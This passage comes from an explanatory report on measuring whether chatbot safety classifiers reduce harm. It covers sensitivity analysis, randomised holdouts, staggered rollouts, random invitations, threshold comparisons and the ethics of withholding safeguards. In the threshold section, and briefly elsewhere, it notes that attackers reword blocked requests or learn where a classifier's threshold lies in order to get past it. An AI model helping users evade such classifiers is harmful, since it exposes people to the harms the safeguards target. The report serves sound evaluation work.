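A confounder can be strongly related to both treatment and outcome without biasing the estimate if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, because ρ is then zero. Setting ρ to 1 gives the worst case.

In the running example, adjusting for the single flag gives an estimated rise in risk of 0.63 percentage points, although the true average effect is a fall of 0.6 points. The scale factor is 0.29. If R²_Y and R²_D were both 2.1%, the worst-case bias would be just large enough to reduce the estimate to zero. This threshold, called the robustness value, is low here, so the analyst has good reason to doubt that the safeguard increases harm.

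To decide what strength is plausible, analysts often compare the missing confounder with a measured one. The flag has an R²_Y of 3.3% and an R²_D of 9.2%. If the missing confounder were as strong as the flag, the range of possible effects would run from a fall of 1.0 points to a rise of 2.3 points, which includes the true effect. If the analyst also set ρ to 0.5, the range would narrow to between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 1.5 points, which excludes the true effect. In this example, the part of intent that the flag misses has an R²_Y of 8.4%, an R²_D of 6.5% and a ρ of 0.55. It predicts harm better than the flag does, but the analyst cannot learn this from the log.

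An older approach limits how far the confounder can change the odds of treatment for any unit. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary, because the bias depends on averages. In the running example with no features, accounts with harmful intent have 10.5 times the overall odds of meeting the safeguard, but they are only 5% of accounts. An analyst who knew only the 10.5 would have to allow for a treatment term, √[R²_D / (1 − R²_D)], as large as 2.4, when it is actually 0.42.

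The Windows study by Young and Dillon shows how the usual reading of these numbers can mislead. Its estimate for the targeted outcome was too large, at 54% against 43% in the experiment, yet the robustness value was about 75%. Hardly any plausible confounder could have reduced the estimate to zero, and one as strong as total device usage was for the general outcome would have moved it by only about one point. The estimate for general performance matched the experiment, but its robustness value was only 1.3% with ρ set to 0.5.

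The robustness value depends heavily on the size of the effect, because a weaker confounder is enough to reduce a small effect to zero. The feature changed the targeted outcome a great deal and general performance very little. The check was right about the sign of the large effect, which was never in doubt. Young and Dillon recommend also testing estimates against values other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. For a safeguard, the analyst could ask how strong a confounder would have to be to reduce the benefit to the minimum that justifies blocking legitimate users.

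Their choice of benchmark was also a judgement. No measured feature predicted the targeted outcome well, so the missing confounder would have looked harmless if compared with those features. They instead used a stronger benchmark taken from the other outcome, but even a confounder that strong would not have accounted for the error.

### Holding the safeguard back at random

In a randomised holdout, the company turns on the safeguard for everyone except a randomly chosen group. Intent then doesn't affect who is in which group, so the analyst can compare the two groups' rates of harm directly. The analyst must assume that one account's assignment does not affect another account's outcome, and that the company detects harm equally well in both groups. The comparison estimates the average effect of turning the safeguard on across everyone in the trial, including people who never trigger it.

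The number of accounts needed in each group, for a 5% significance level and 80% power, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the risks without and with the safeguard. Power is the probability that the trial will detect the effect if it exists. In the running example, the risks are 1.19% if no account meets the safeguard and 0.595% if every account does, so n is about 3,900. If harmful events were a hundred times rarer, n would be about 395,000. A large chatbot company could still run such a trial, but a small one probably could not.

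These figures apply to a safeguard that acts on every account in its group, such as a change of model. A classifier, however, acts only on accounts that trigger it. If 60% of accounts with harmful intent and 10% of the others trigger it, turning it on reduces the overall risk only from 1.19% to 0.88%, and the trial needs about 16,800 accounts per group.

Running the classifier silently in the holdout group recovers much of the lost statistical power, because the analyst can then compare only the accounts that triggered it. The comparison starts at each account's first trigger, which the safeguard can't yet have influenced. About 910 such accounts per group are enough, and a group of 7,300 accounts would contain that many.

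Users can undermine a holdout by switching to another account that happens to be in it, so the company should assign linked accounts to the same group. If the treatment is optional, people in the control group can also turn it on themselves. Microsoft prevented this in its Windows experiment by blocking the new feature on control-group devices during the two-week trial.

### Staggered rollouts

A company that wants everyone to have the safeguard soon can introduce it in waves, assigning accounts to waves at random. For each week, the analyst compares accounts that already have the safeguard with accounts that don't yet have it. Outside events affect both groups, so they don't distort the comparison as they would in a before-and-after study.

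This design assumes that people do not change their behaviour while they wait for the safeguard. It can estimate the effect only until the last wave gets the safeguard, because after that no comparison group is left. If attackers need six months to learn how to get around a classifier, a four-week rollout will overstate the classifier's lasting benefit.

Users who hear about the safeguard from users in earlier waves can bias the comparison in either direction. Some may become careful before the safeguard reaches them, which hides part of the effect. Others may hurry to finish what they are doing, which raises harm in the waiting group and exaggerates the effect. Short delays also leave less time for events to occur. If the events in the running example were spread evenly over a year, a one-month comparison would need about 47,000 accounts per group instead of 3,900.

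### Random invitations

Some safeguards are optional, such as a setting that adds reminders to take breaks. The company can leave the choice to users but send an invitation to a random half of them. The invitation then serves as an instrument. Let Z = 1 for accounts that receive it. The estimated effect is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0])

The estimate is the difference in harm between invited and uninvited accounts, divided by the difference in how many turned on the safeguard.

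Shi and colleagues explain that a valid instrument must also be independent of unmeasured confounders. Random invitations meet this condition by design. The method needs one further assumption, commonly that the invitation does not discourage anyone who would otherwise have turned on the safeguard. The formula then gives the safeguard's effect on people who turn it on because of the invitation.

Those people may be far from typical. Suppose that, when invited, 10% of ordinary users and 2% of users with harmful intent turn on the safeguard, and that nobody does so otherwise. The trial would estimate that the safeguard reduces harm by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the whole population. It would also need about 4.8 million accounts per group, because so few people turn on the safeguard when invited. The estimate would also be wrong if the invitation itself affected harm, for example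 by making an attacker more careful or encouraging a lonely person to call a friend, because the formula would attribute that change to the safeguard.

### Comparing requests on either side of a threshold

If a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.80, requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but only the second is blocked. A regression discontinuity design compares harm just above and just below the threshold to estimate the effect of blocking without randomisation. It assumes that the risk of harm would change smoothly with the score if there were no safeguard, and that nothing else happens at the threshold, such as an automatic review by staff.

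The estimate applies only to requests with scores near the threshold. It can help a company decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but it provides little information about the highest-scoring requests.

Users can bias this comparison by rewording their requests until they pass. Suppose 1,000 people make requests that score just above the threshold and 1,000 make requests that score just below it, and 100 people in each group have harmful intent. With the risks from the running example, the ratio would be 0.5. If half of the blocked attackers reword their requests and end up just below the threshold, and the analyst uses their final scores, the ratio falls to 0.2. The safeguard would then seem to prevent about 80% of harm, even though half of the attackers it blocked had got past it.

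Using each person's first score solves this problem and gives a ratio of 0.73, which correctly includes the attackers who got through on their second attempt. An unusually large number of requests just below the threshold suggests that people have learned where it is. If they have learned to word even their first request to stay below the threshold, the people on either side of it are no longer comparable, and using the first score doesn't help.

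### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

The objection to a holdout is that the company leaves people exposed to harm it believes it could prevent. The victims may be people who never used the chatbot and could not agree to take part.

One reply is that the company doesn't yet know whether the safeguard works. It may only frustrate people with legitimate questions, and without a trial the company could keep it for years. This reply is persuasive for a new classifier with many false alarms, but much weaker for a safeguard that already has strong evidence that it works.

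A shorter trial needs more accounts, so shortening the delay spreads the harm over more people and hardly changes the total. When events are rare and the two groups are equal in size, detecting a halving of risk with 80% power requires a holdout with about 23 harmful events that the safeguard would have prevented. That number is the same for the trial with 3,900 accounts per group, the one with 395,000, and the one-month comparison with 47,000. The argument for delay is stronger when the company can't launch everywhere at once, because some people have to wait anyway and choosing them at random is fair.

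A better design can reduce the number of preventable events that occur during the experiment. If everyone outside the holdout has the safeguard, the protected group is far larger, so about 2,600 unprotected accounts are enough, and roughly 15 preventable events would occur. Silent triggers also help. For the classifier that reaches only some accounts, about 52 preventable events would occur if all accounts were compared in two equal groups, and about 23 if only those that triggered it were compared.

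The company can also randomise only near the threshold. It might always block requests that score above 0.90, never block those below 0.70, and choose at random in between. The requests that look most dangerous are then still blocked, and random choice makes blocked and unblocked requests comparable across the middle range, which a fixed threshold does not. The result applies only to borderline requests, but those are the ones the company is least sure how to handle.

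Twenty-three preventable events may be tolerable if the outcome is a spam message, but not if it is a suicide or a serious attack. For severe harms, a company could compare two versions of a safeguard instead of withholding it, or measure an earlier, milder outcome, such as whether the model gave a substandard reply. If it measures the milder outcome, it also has to argue that fewer substandard replies mean less harm.

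### Pairing logs with a trial

In 2025, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab combined log analysis with an experiment to study emotional use of ChatGPT (*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*). OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions and linked features of users' conversations to their survey answers. The MIT team ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people, varying features such as the model's personality and whether people used text or voice.

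In the logs, the vast majority of conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement, and even among heavy users of the voice mode, only a small group showed them often. The researchers point out that averages over the whole platform may therefore hide any effect on this group. A company could use such findings to decide whom to recruit for a trial.

The trial could show the effects of some design choices, and a more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the link between longer daily use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. The unhappiest participants may have chosen to use it most, which is the same problem that intent causes in a safeguard study.

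A trial of this size works for loneliness because every participant can report how lonely they are. It would be far too small for rare harms, since even the running example needs 3,900 accounts per group. The trial also can't serve as a randomised benchmark for the log analysis, because OpenAI and MIT Media Lab used the two methods to study different aspects of usage. To measure the error in an effect estimated from logs, a company would need to estimate the same effect with both methods.

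### What should a company record at the moment of exposure?

Most of these checks and designs depend on information that is hard or impossible to reconstruct later, so the company should record it for every request the classifier examines, including those it lets through.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The account's random group and its probability of being in that group | Comparing groups correctly even if the company changes their sizes during the trial |
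| Every trigger, including silent ones in the holdout | Limiting the comparison to accounts that the safeguard could have affected |
| The score of the first attempt, the threshold and the classifier version | Comparing requests near the threshold despite rewording |
| What the system decided to do and what the user actually saw | Distinguishing a safeguard that failed from one that never appeared |
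| A copy of the account's features at that moment | Keeping later deletions and corrections out of the adjustment |
| Known links to other accounts | Treating one person's accounts as a single unit |
| The probability that staff would review the account | Correcting for harm that the company looked for more often in one group |

Much of this is numbers and labels, so the company can keep it without keeping the conversations. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's classifiers returned only their classifications and retained no text. But without the text, nobody can later recheck a doubtful label or apply a better classifier to the same messages. A company could ask a small random sample of users for permission to keep their full conversations for that purpose, though people with harmful intent are the least likely to agree.
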